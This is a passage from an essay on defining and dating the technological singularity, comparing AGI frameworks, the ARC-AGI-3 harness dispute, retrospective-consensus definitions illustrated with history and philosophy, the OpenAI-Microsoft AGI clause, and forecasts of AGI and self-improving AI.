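*Position*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), replaced the single boundary with levels. "Emerging AGI" handles a wide range of non-physical tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most such tasks. Higher levels require the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally performance beyond any human. On each task, an AI system is compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the Emerging level.

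Earlier definitions of AGI fall at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so general, a standard that corresponds to Emerging AGI. Most other definitions fit Competent best. OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to the 99th-percentile level. Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI might bring rapid social change, but they wanted to describe a path to AGI without a single endpoint. Using their levels to date a singularity therefore requires choosing one as the boundary.

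The levels also grade performance finely but treat generality as all or nothing. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality too, and one of its levels requires mastery of most human cognitive domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as a score of 100% across ten equally weighted abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The definition's web page gives scores only for those two models, both of which are well behind the leading systems of late 2026.

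A score of 57% seems to put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI, but this depends on how one averages the abilities. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the score using the generalised mean

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score for each of $n$ abilities. When $p$ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and brilliance at mathematics can make up for having no memory. Lower values of $p$ give the weakest abilities more influence. By Fourati's figures, GPT-5 scores 58% when $p$ is 1, 50% when it is 0.5, 16% when it is 0, and 0% when it is −1.

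The 16% is partly an artefact of how Fourati handled zeros. When $p$ is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability scores zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a number a thousand times smaller would have halved the result to 8%. But the general objection to averaging is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They recommend publishing a system's whole profile, because a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory.

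*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus, a sceptic about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases, Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. At those odds, Brundage has to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to be fair to him.

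A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries demand more than AGI, since very few people could produce any of them. The objection matters because a system that could do everything else on the list would complete only seven tasks, which is below the pass mark. The list came partly from an essay about matching leading humans, so it was not purely a test for AGI. An earlier list by Marcus had a different problem, because it included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires a robot body. Morris and colleagues noted that failing tasks on that list might show that a system is not AGI, but passing them all might not be enough to show that it is.

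Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has no pass mark. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. They would compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report what percentage of the sample it outperforms in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

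| Definition or framework | Comparison group | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile on most non-physical tasks | ChatGPT fell short in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Full marks in ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| Marcus and Brundage | Leading humans, for some tasks | Eight of ten tasks | Judges decide at the end of 2027 |
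| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with secondary education | None | A profile of ten faculties |

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows that a system can do extremely well on one test without settling whether it is AGI. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar game-like environments. It follows François Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation as the demands of these environments. People generally score close to 100%, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By late July 2026, the best AI score was about 30%.

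Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the other also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the higher score, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI.

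Part of this dispute is about what to measure. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model is getting harder to separate from the rest of the system. They admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person has become more intelligent after being given a calculator. For dating a turning point in history, the whole system seems the better choice, since that is what people will use, and this favours the 99.9%.

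Even a perfect score would not make Astra AGI. ARC Prize's refusal is consistent with praise from its own Greg Kamradt, whom OpenAI quotes as calling Astra a "meaningful step change". Hendrycks and colleagues classify the ARC challenge under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten abilities. GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, so perfect reasoning alone would have raised its total from 57% to 60%. Astra has probably improved in other ways, but its ARC-AGI-3 score cannot show that. The test was better at ruling AGI out, because leading models that scored below 1% clearly lacked an ability that almost everyone has.

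### Crossing the boundary one skill at a time

AI systems are reaching human level at different times in different skills. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that AI capabilities are "spiky". He considers AI already superintelligent at mathematics in many ways, but still lacking in some aspects of common sense. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that this is because AI models learn largely from records of human behaviour. Some brain functions shape that behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so models don't acquire them well. If this is right, training on more of the same data may not close the gaps, even as the strongest skills keep improving.

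Suppose that AI reaches human level in ten abilities in years 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 16 and 25. If AGI requires most of them, it arrives in year 6. If it requires eight, it arrives in year 11, and if it requires all ten, it arrives in year 25. People could agree on when AI reached human level in each ability and still give dates for AGI that are 19 years apart.

This also affects the trigger version, because by year 25 the first ability has had 24 years to improve beyond human level. A system that met the strictest definition of AGI would probably be far superhuman at most things, so AGI and superintelligence might arrive almost together, leaving little for AGI to trigger.

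It can be hard to tell whether AI has crossed the boundary even for a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge amount of text each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They argue that such workarounds hide the weakness, and that rereading becomes impractical for work that builds up over weeks. But Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how, so they would count a workaround as memory if it kept working for weeks.

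### The vagueness argument

If AI improves gradually, one can argue that the boundary does not exist:

1. Some early language model was clearly not AGI.
2. Developers improve AI in small steps, and no single small step turns a system that is not AGI into one that is.
3. It follows that no system they reach by small steps is AGI, however capable it becomes.
4. That is absurd, because enough small steps could lead to a system that outperforms every human at everything.
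5. So either some particular step creates AGI, or there is no exact point at which it arrives.
6. If there is such a step, the systems just before and after it are almost identical, so nothing important happens there. If there isn't, the boundary has no date. Either way, AGI cannot be a turning point in history.

This is a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. The usual reply is that historians often use vague boundaries. Nobody can name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but in Britain it clearly began between 1700 and 1850. A transition can separate two periods without an exact date, provided it is short compared with the periods. The last step of the argument is therefore wrong, because a turning point can take years.

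The reply works for historians, who can describe the change afterwards. It is less helpful to anyone who needs a date, which is why Marcus and Brundage had to appoint judges. The reply also assumes that the transition will be short compared with what follows. Some people thought AGI had arrived in 2023, and others still disagreed in late 2026. If superintelligence arrived a few years later, the dispute over whether AGI had arrived could last longer than the period between undisputed AGI and superintelligence. The vagueness would then matter, because most of the interesting events would fall inside the blurred boundary.

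### AGI without change, and change without AGI

Suppose a company demonstrates a system that can do any desk work a well-educated adult can do. It costs $5,000 an hour to run, and regulators keep it out of medicine and law, so society hardly changes for ten years. Morris and colleagues would call it AGI from the day of the demonstration, because they define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. The singularity therefore happened that day on the identity version, but on the trigger version it still has not happened after ten years.

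A defender of the identity version can reply that people often date a turning point by its cause. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but it changed few lives before 1945. If AI transforms society in the eleventh year, the demonstration will look like a sensible date for the singularity. But if no transformation ever follows, hardly anyone would call the demonstration the singularity. The identity version therefore needs a condition about consequences, which means people could not be sure on the day AGI arrived that the singularity had happened.

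Suppose that AI systems write nearly all software, design most new drugs and plan military campaigns, but fail every test for AGI because they cannot remember last week's conversations or follow the plot of a film. On the identity version, the singularity would still be in the future, even though work, medicine and war had already changed beyond recognition.

This is the more serious problem, because AI's uneven abilities make it quite likely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI that can create pandemic pathogens and AI that can attack power grids might come before AGI. Recursive AI might also come first. If machines master AI research early, their self-improvement could run away while they still fail tests of hearing or memory. If defenders of this boundary lowered the threshold for AGI until such systems qualified, AGI would mean little more than AI that transforms society, and people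 could tell whether AGI had arrived only after the transformation.

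## The singularity as what later generations agree happened

If people can recognize the singularity only after it has transformed their world, they could let later generations decide whether it happened. Under the retrospective-consensus definition, the singularity happened when later scientists or historians agree that it did, so nobody today has to choose a growth rate or a list of tasks as the test.

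No standard text sets out this definition, though a few writers come close in passing. Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, doubts there will be a "single magic moment that our descendants think of as the singularity", which makes the descendants' opinion the test. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) requires AGI to be replicated and made "visible" as well as built, so a system that one laboratory built once and kept secret would not count. This condition concerns recognition, though it doesn't mention historians. The rest of the definition has to come from people who say only hindsight will reveal the singularity, and from contracts and betting questions that leave a decision to a group.

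### Evidence of the event, or what makes it the event

Anil Seth argues in Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. To qualify, he says, it has "got to be good at everything and change everything." Nick Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole. According to The Week, he said that a person who crosses the event horizon notices no change, yet is cut off from the rest of the universe forever. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, takes him to mean that people living through the singularity may be unable to tell when it happens.

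Bostrom and Seth both assume that there is a fact to discover. Bostrom's traveller has crossed the horizon even if nobody ever works out when, and AI could meet Seth's standard in a year when most experts denied it. Their views therefore fit what could be called the evidential reading, on which the singularity is some event, such as runaway self-improvement, and later experts' agreement is the best evidence of whether and when it occurred. On the constitutive reading, the agreement itself makes an event the singularity, so the experts have no further fact to get right or wrong.

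A jury's guilty verdict works in both ways. It is evidence that the defendant committed the crime, and it also makes the defendant a convicted criminal, even if the jury is mistaken about the crime.

Only the constitutive reading is a separate definition. The evidential reading uses later consensus to check whether the singularity happened, so anyone who accepts it still needs one of the other definitions of what the singularity is.

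The two readings give different answers when everyone overlooks the singularity. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson wrote in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine that the singularity has already happened and "We missed it." His mother's generation was born into a world of firelight and horses and died in one connected by electronics, while he expected to die in much the same world he was born into. Bisson could be right on the evidential reading even if nobody ever agrees with him, but on the constitutive reading he is wrong unless some later generation does. The constitutive reading also rules out Vinge's possibility of a singularity that "is not recognizable."

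The word "when" in the definition can also mislead. If historians agree in 2090 that the singularity happened in 2031, their agreement makes 2031 the date of the singularity, not 2090.

### What nobody could know in 1618

On the constitutive reading, something in 2090 would help to make a statement about 2031 true. This may seem to require backwards causation, but the philosopher Arthur Danto showed in *Narrative Sentences* (1962) that historians write sentences of this kind all the time. A narrative sentence, in Danto's sense, refers to at least two events at different times and describes the earlier one in the light of the later. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Rebels in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors out of a window that year, and fighting followed, but nobody could know then that the Thirty Years War had begun, because it lasted until 1648.

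Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and immediately writes it down. In 1618, the Chronicler could not have written that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description also depends on what happened over the next thirty years.

If "singularity" means the start of a transformation, "The singularity began in 2026" is a narrative sentence, and even perfect monitoring of every AI laboratory in 2026 could not establish that it was true. This is a stronger reason for relying on hindsight than Seth's point about exponential curves, which raises a problem that better measurements could partly overcome. But it applies only to definitions that include later consequences, such as Thorstad's requirement of a discontinuity in human history. It does not apply to whether world output grew by more than 20% in a given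 year, because that does not depend on later years.

Bostrom's comparison to an event horizon has the same feature, though he used it to make a simpler point. An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light can never escape, so its location now depends on what falls in later. If a star is going to fall into the black hole tomorrow, the horizon is already slightly larger today than it would otherwise be, and no measurement near it could detect this.

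Danto's argument supports hindsight but not the constitutive reading. Thirty years of war make the sentence about 1618 true, and it would still be true if every record had burned in 1700 and nobody remembered the fighting. Historians do decide which battles belong to one war, and some have treated the Thirty Years War as part of a longer European struggle. Later opinion can plausibly settle that kind of question about the singularity too, such as whether AI and the internet belong to one transformation or two.

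### Agreement without a date

Even in hindsight, people might not be able to date the singularity. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery* (1962), asked when chemists discovered oxygen. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected the gas by heating red oxide of mercury, but he took it for nitrous oxide. The next year he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists thought burning materials gave off. Antoine Lavoisier at first thought the gas was pure air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main components of the atmosphere.

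Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing takes time, because people have to recognise both that it exists and what it is. He thought it safe to say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777 or soon after. Any exact date in between is arbitrary, even though chemists and historians have had more than two centuries to look into the matter and lack no crucial fact.

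A laboratory could be running the first AI system whose improvements compound and, like Priestley with oxygen, misunderstand what it had. It might think of the system as an unusually good new model. Historians could later agree about everything the laboratory did and thought, and still be unable to say when the singularity began.

Kuhn made an exception for discoveries that a theory had predicted, such as radio waves, the neutrino and the missing elements of the periodic table, because researchers knew what they were looking for and recognised it when they found it. People have been predicting the singularity for decades too, but they have predicted different things. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's gradual change, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal.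 People could treat each new ability as another sign that Altman's singularity had arrived. Historians may find Kurzweil's singularity easy to date, but Altman's would be harder, as the discovery of oxygen is.

### Three turning points that experts have judged

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit, dates American recessions. On 1 December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The committee defined a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, but it had no formula for applying that definition. Measures of total output showed no clear peak, and one was still rising in spring 2008. The committee gave more weight to employment, which had peaked in December 2007. In September 2010, it announced that the recession had ended in June 2009.

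This is close to the evidential reading, because people had lost their jobs long before the committee met, and it could have chosen the wrong month. The choice of month still depended partly on the committee's judgment, since the indicators conflicted and it had to decide which mattered most.

Geologists had a more formal task when they voted on the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch named after human influence. A working group had proposed that it began in 1952, ending the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago. The proposed marker was plutonium from hydrogen-bomb tests, found in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. In March 2024, the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four. The subcommission's chair and one of its vice-chairs disputed the validity of the vote, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result later that month.

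The geologists who voted against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch did not dispute that humans had changed the planet. One objection was that a 1952 start date left out thousands of years of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Some critics preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, a looser category that does not need to begin everywhere at once. The vote determined whether the Anthropocene became a formal epoch, since an interval becomes one only if the official bodies approve it, but it had no bearing on what people had done to the atmosphere or the oceans. A similar committee could reject the claim that a singularity had occurred while agreeing that AI had transformed the world.

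The name "Industrial Revolution" came into use gradually, without any official decision. The earliest known use is in a letter of July 1799, in which the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto claimed that France had already begun an industrial revolution. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied the phrase to Britain in 1837, and Friedrich Engels used it in 1845. It became standard among English-speaking historians after Arnold Toynbee's lectures, which started their account in 1760, were published in 1884.

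Agreement that the Industrial Revolution happened has outlasted some of the evidence for it. In 1985, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output grew by about 1.3% a year from 1780 to 1801, compared with an earlier estimate of about 2%. His estimate made the sudden take-off that many historians had described look much more gradual. Rondo Cameron, another economic historian, had already called the term "Industrial Revolution" a misnomer. Most historians kept the name but changed their account of what it referred to.

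| Turning point | Who decided | Rule set in advance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recession of December 2007 | A standing committee | A general definition, with no formula | About 1 year |
| Anthropocene epoch, proposed start 1952 | A vote that needed a 60% majority | Formal requirements, including a marker in the rock or sediment | 72 years |
| Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 | Nobody in particular | None | About 120 years, to Toynbee's lectures |

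No institution has the authority to rule on whether the singularity happened, so the question would probably be settled as it was for the Industrial Revolution. This makes the constitutive reading, on which consensus creates the event, less precise than it sounds. A committee's decision has a date, but historians could reasonably say that the consensus on the Industrial Revolution formed in the 1840s or the 1880s. On this reading, anyone who doubts that a consensus exists yet must also doubt that there was a singularity.

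### A panel and a poll for AGI

Under OpenAI and Microsoft's October 2025 agreement, an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that AGI had arrived (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition of AGI to apply. The panel replaced the reported $100 billion profit test, which Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces to a 2023 agreement.

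OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict, and Microsoft from a late one. The word "verify" implies that AGI would exist before the panel recognised it, as on the evidential reading. For the payments, though, the panel's verdict was constitutive, because OpenAI would have kept sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, even if AGI already existed.

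The panel no longer seems to exist. In February 2026, the two companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April they amended the agreement, and OpenAI (2026) announced, without mentioning a panel, that its payments would continue through 2030, subject to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that wording that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) states that no independent panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. OpenAI therefore apparently didn't need anyone to verify its claim when it declared the AGI era in September 2026.

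A question on the prediction market Manifold relies more purely on consensus. It asks whether six months or fewer will pass between AGI and superintelligence. Each month, a poll asks users whether "weak" AGI exists, defined only as AGI that need not manipulate the physical world. The period begins in the first month with more yes votes than no votes, and a similar poll about superintelligence determines when it ends. When the question opened, a third of voters thought weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025.

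The question's creator argued that other markets rely on arbitrary criteria one person chose, while this one relies on the community. But the rules also cover the case in which a majority recognises superintelligence before it recognises AGI, "in a contradiction". The polls could produce that result because they measure what voters are willing to call AGI or superintelligence. They could also cross 50% if sceptics left the site, even if no AI system had changed.

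Another Manifold question, *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?*, uses agreement as evidence. It defines the event as AI reaching AGI and entering rapid, recursive self-improvement that leads far beyond human ability. A broad expert consensus that some breakthrough heralds superintelligence could confirm it, as could clear reports of self-improvement or unprecedented effects on society. A brief leap followed by a plateau would not count, even if people called it an intelligence explosion.

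### Agreeing about what?

The constitutive reading looks circular. If "singularity" just means whatever later experts agree was the singularity, those experts can't check the evidence from, say, 2031 against the definition, because the definition refers them back to their own conclusion. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) raises a related doubt. It suggests that the notion may not be coherent, because existing accounts disagree about the singularity's causes, its timescale and even whether the resulting superintelligence would be machine or posthuman.

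The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best available answer in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), though he was writing about words such as "gold" and "elm". Many people who use the word "elm" cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they still mean elms because they rely on experts who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

Putnam extended the idea to later experts. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every test for gold known in his time, but modern chemists could show that it was something else. Putnam held that Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, even though nobody alive then could have corrected him. Archimedes used the word for the same substance that later chemists analysed, without knowing what made it gold. Someone in 2026 could likewise mean something definite by "singularity" and leave it to later experts to find out what it is.

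This works for gold because Archimedes had samples of it, which connected his word to the metal that chemists later studied. If the singularity has not happened, nobody has a sample of it. The nearest substitutes are earlier turning points, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, which Robin Hanson treats as singularities of the same kind. Later historians could ask whether AI caused another one.

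The New Atlantis quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's claim that the singularity has already happened, is usually called the Industrial Revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. He finds everything people expect of a singularity in the long nineteenth century, including unpredictable exponential growth in technology and a disorienting transformation of human life. Historians largely agree that this transformation took place, but hardly any of them call it the singularity. If later generations must agree on the word, Shalizi is wrong, but if they only need to agree that something of the right kind happened, he may well be right. Anyone who defines the singularity by later consensus has to specify which kind of agreement counts, and the second kind requires a description of the right kind of event, so the definition no longer depends on consensus alone.

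A rough description can also fix what a term refers to, as a sample does. Someone could use "the singularity" for the largest transformation that AI brings about, if there is one, and let later experts determine what it was. They might find more than one candidate. Putnam mentions that "jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Historians might similarly find that AI began to improve itself in one decade and transformed society in another, and that people had been using one word for both.

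Putnam's account still favours the evidential reading, because chemists discovered what gold is and did not make it gold by agreeing. The constitutive reading needs a stronger claim, such as Henry Jackman's argument in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) that a community's later usage can help determine what its earlier words meant. If today's use of "singularity" fits both the start of self-improvement and the later change in society, and historians settle on the first, then perhaps that is what people meant all along. This seems the most defensible form of the constitutive reading. It avoids the circle because current usage narrows the options before historians choose, but it also limits them to events that other definitions already describe.

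### A verdict that comes too late

A definition that depends on the judgment of later historians can't help anyone who has to make a decision now. When the NBER's committee announced the 2007–09 recession, it was about two-thirds over. A similar delay would matter more during an intelligence explosion. If AI capability doubled every month, it would double twelve times before a committee that took a year announced the explosion.

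One reply is that people rarely need the label to act. The Federal Reserve started cutting interest rates in September 2007, and Congress passed a stimulus in February 2008, ten months before the announcement of the recession. They watched house prices, lending and jobs. Governments could also watch how much AI research runs without people and set rules that take effect at a certain level, without asking whether the singularity has begun. This is fair, but it supports the objection, since governments would base their decisions on the measurements and thresholds and make no use of the later verdict. The authorities in 2008 also knew roughly which signs to trust because they had been through many recessions.

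Another reply is that people can act on a forecast of the verdict. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2040 and a 40% chance that historians would call such a transformation the singularity. If they would call nothing else the singularity, the chance of a singularity by 2040 on the constitutive reading is 20%. But a government preparing for 2040 needs the 50% figure, because the 20% also depends on a guess about which word historians will use.

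OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, needed a trigger for their contract. They replaced the expert verdict with fixed dates. According to Exame, this spares Microsoft from depending on an abstract definition that is hard to prove.

### Who will be there to agree

Some of the people who worry most about the singularity think it could kill everyone. If a superintelligent AI did so in 2040, there would be no later historians to agree that a singularity had happened. On the constitutive reading, it would therefore not have happened, even though this is one of the outcomes people use the word to warn about. On the evidential reading, it would still have happened, because later agreement is only evidence of a singularity.

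One repair is to count AI systems among the later scientists. Putnam defers to experts because they know more, and AI systems might be the best historians available. But copies of one model that give the same answer don't provide independent opinions, and the company that trained the model may have influenced the answer. Whether a singularity had occurred would also depend on whether the surviving AI systems took any interest in history.

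Leaving AI out of the consensus is a problem even if humans survive. Human historians in 2100 may get most of their evidence and analysis from AI systems, so their agreement might not be independent of those systems. It would also be odd to count only people's judgments if AI understood the period much better than any person did.

A defender of the consensus view could instead appeal to what well-informed investigators would agree on if they had enough time, whether or not any exist. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly explained truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is bound to reach in the end. Appealing to hypothetical agreement allows for a singularity that leaves no survivors, but the defender then has to explain why the investigators would agree. If they would agree because AI improved itself and transformed the world, those facts make it the singularity, and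 the consensus is again only evidence for it.

It is also unclear whose judgment should count. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology. They conclude that "expertise" on the subject should include more than technical knowledge. An AI researcher can judge whether a system designed its successor, but may know less than a historian of the steam engine about whether this was a turning point in history. Recessions and rock layers each have a profession that studies them and more or less accepted procedures for settling disputes, but the singularity has neither.

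Historians, too, can overestimate the changes of their own time. Fisher and Severini recall that the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal mining and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams was predicting, which is harder than looking back, but his mistake is a reason to want historians to judge the singularity from some distance in time.

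### When agreement never comes

Later experts may continue to disagree about whether the singularity happened. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports on two South African experts who accept the same test but reach different conclusions. More evidence might resolve their disagreement, but it is less likely to resolve the more common kind, in which people disagree about the test itself.

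People's standards also change as they get used to AI. Seth makes this point in Live Science about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He calls it a test of human gullibility and says the benchmark keeps moving because "what it takes to convince us changes". Likewise, each generation might consider the AI it grew up with ordinary and expect the singularity to come later, even if someone from 2020 would have found its world unrecognisable.

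A turning point can also look less important as time passes. Modis, in a 2012 passage reprinted in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), recalled someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list of milestones. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was. If importance fades as events recede, people in any century will see milestones becoming more frequent towards their own time and may conclude that a singularity is near. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* replies that a handful of the most important milestones from the past 700,000 years would probably keep their importance. That is plausible for the control of fire, which has stayed important, but it doesn't show that AI belongs in the same group.

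On the evidential reading, lasting disagreement is some evidence against a singularity of Seth's kind, because an event that changed everything should be hard to miss, but it is much weaker evidence against a gradual one. Lasting disagreement is a bigger problem for the constitutive reading, which needs a rule for when to stop waiting for a consensus. Historians might agree in 2100 that a singularity happened and agree in 2200 that it didn't. If the latest view always decides, no verdict is final, and requiring the consensus to last fifty years would be as arbitrary as any growth threshold. Manifold's question about an intelligence explosion avoids this by setting a deadline and resolving to no if there is neither a consensus nor other compelling evidence by then. Without a deadline, someone who bets against the singularity on this definition can lose but never collect, because a later generation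 might still decide that it happened.

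## How the choice of definition changes a forecast

The following history is invented. In 2028, an AI system builds a better successor without human help. In 2030, another system passes a test that researchers had chosen in advance as the test for AGI. World output grows by more than 20% in 2033. Technological progress is fastest in 2041 and slows afterward. In 2050, historians agree that the singularity came in 2029.

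| Definition | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 2028 |
| AGI boundary, identity version | 2030 |
| Growth-rate threshold of 20% | 2033 |
| Inflection point, strict version | 2041 |
| Retrospective consensus | 2029 is the date assigned, 2050 the date of agreement |

The event-horizon definition gives no date until someone specifies who is predicting and what.

Suppose four people in 2027 foresee this whole history correctly, and each holds one of the first four definitions. Asked for the chance of a singularity by the end of 2031, two would answer 100% and two would answer 0%, although they agree about everything that will happen. A fifth person, who holds the retrospective definition, would win a bet on a singularity by 2031 because that definition dates it to 2029, but nobody could settle the bet until 2050.

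Adding or subtracting a fixed number of years can't convert a date under one definition into a date under another, because the order of events could also change. In Nordhaus's model, economic growth passes 20% a year without any AI system designing a better one, so growth could reach that threshold before AI starts improving itself, which might never happen.

### Forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI

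The oldest forecasts were about machines more intelligent than people. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, a prediction that The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists as a failure. In 1993, Vinge expected the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The means to build a machine can exist before anyone builds it, so his forecast did not fail when 2023 passed, and the period he gave for the machine's arrival has not ended.

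Kurzweil predicts two separate events, human-level machines in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Comparing the 2045 date with someone else's date for AGI makes his AGI forecast look about sixteen years later than it is.

The forecasting site Metaculus also has two questions about when AGI will arrive. In late July 2026, its forecasters put the first "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the first "general" one in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a set of language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The requirements for a general system include passing a much harder Turing test and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions. The four-year gap therefore includes time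 for progress in robotics, which most definitions of AGI leave out.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about a more demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records.

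It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%.$$

The calculation is rough because the product of two medians isn't exactly the median of the products. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is some time after 2050.

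Anthropic's forecast was far earlier. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That standard is higher than matching a well-educated adult, so an easier definition of AGI cannot explain the earlier date.

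### Forecasts of AI that takes over AI research

Clark's forecast of May 2026 fits the self-improvement definition. He gave AI research and development without human involvement about a 30% chance by 2027 and at least a 60% chance by the end of 2028. In the wording Cunningham quotes, this means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The system only has to be able to do this, so Clark could be right even if every laboratory still employed all its researchers.

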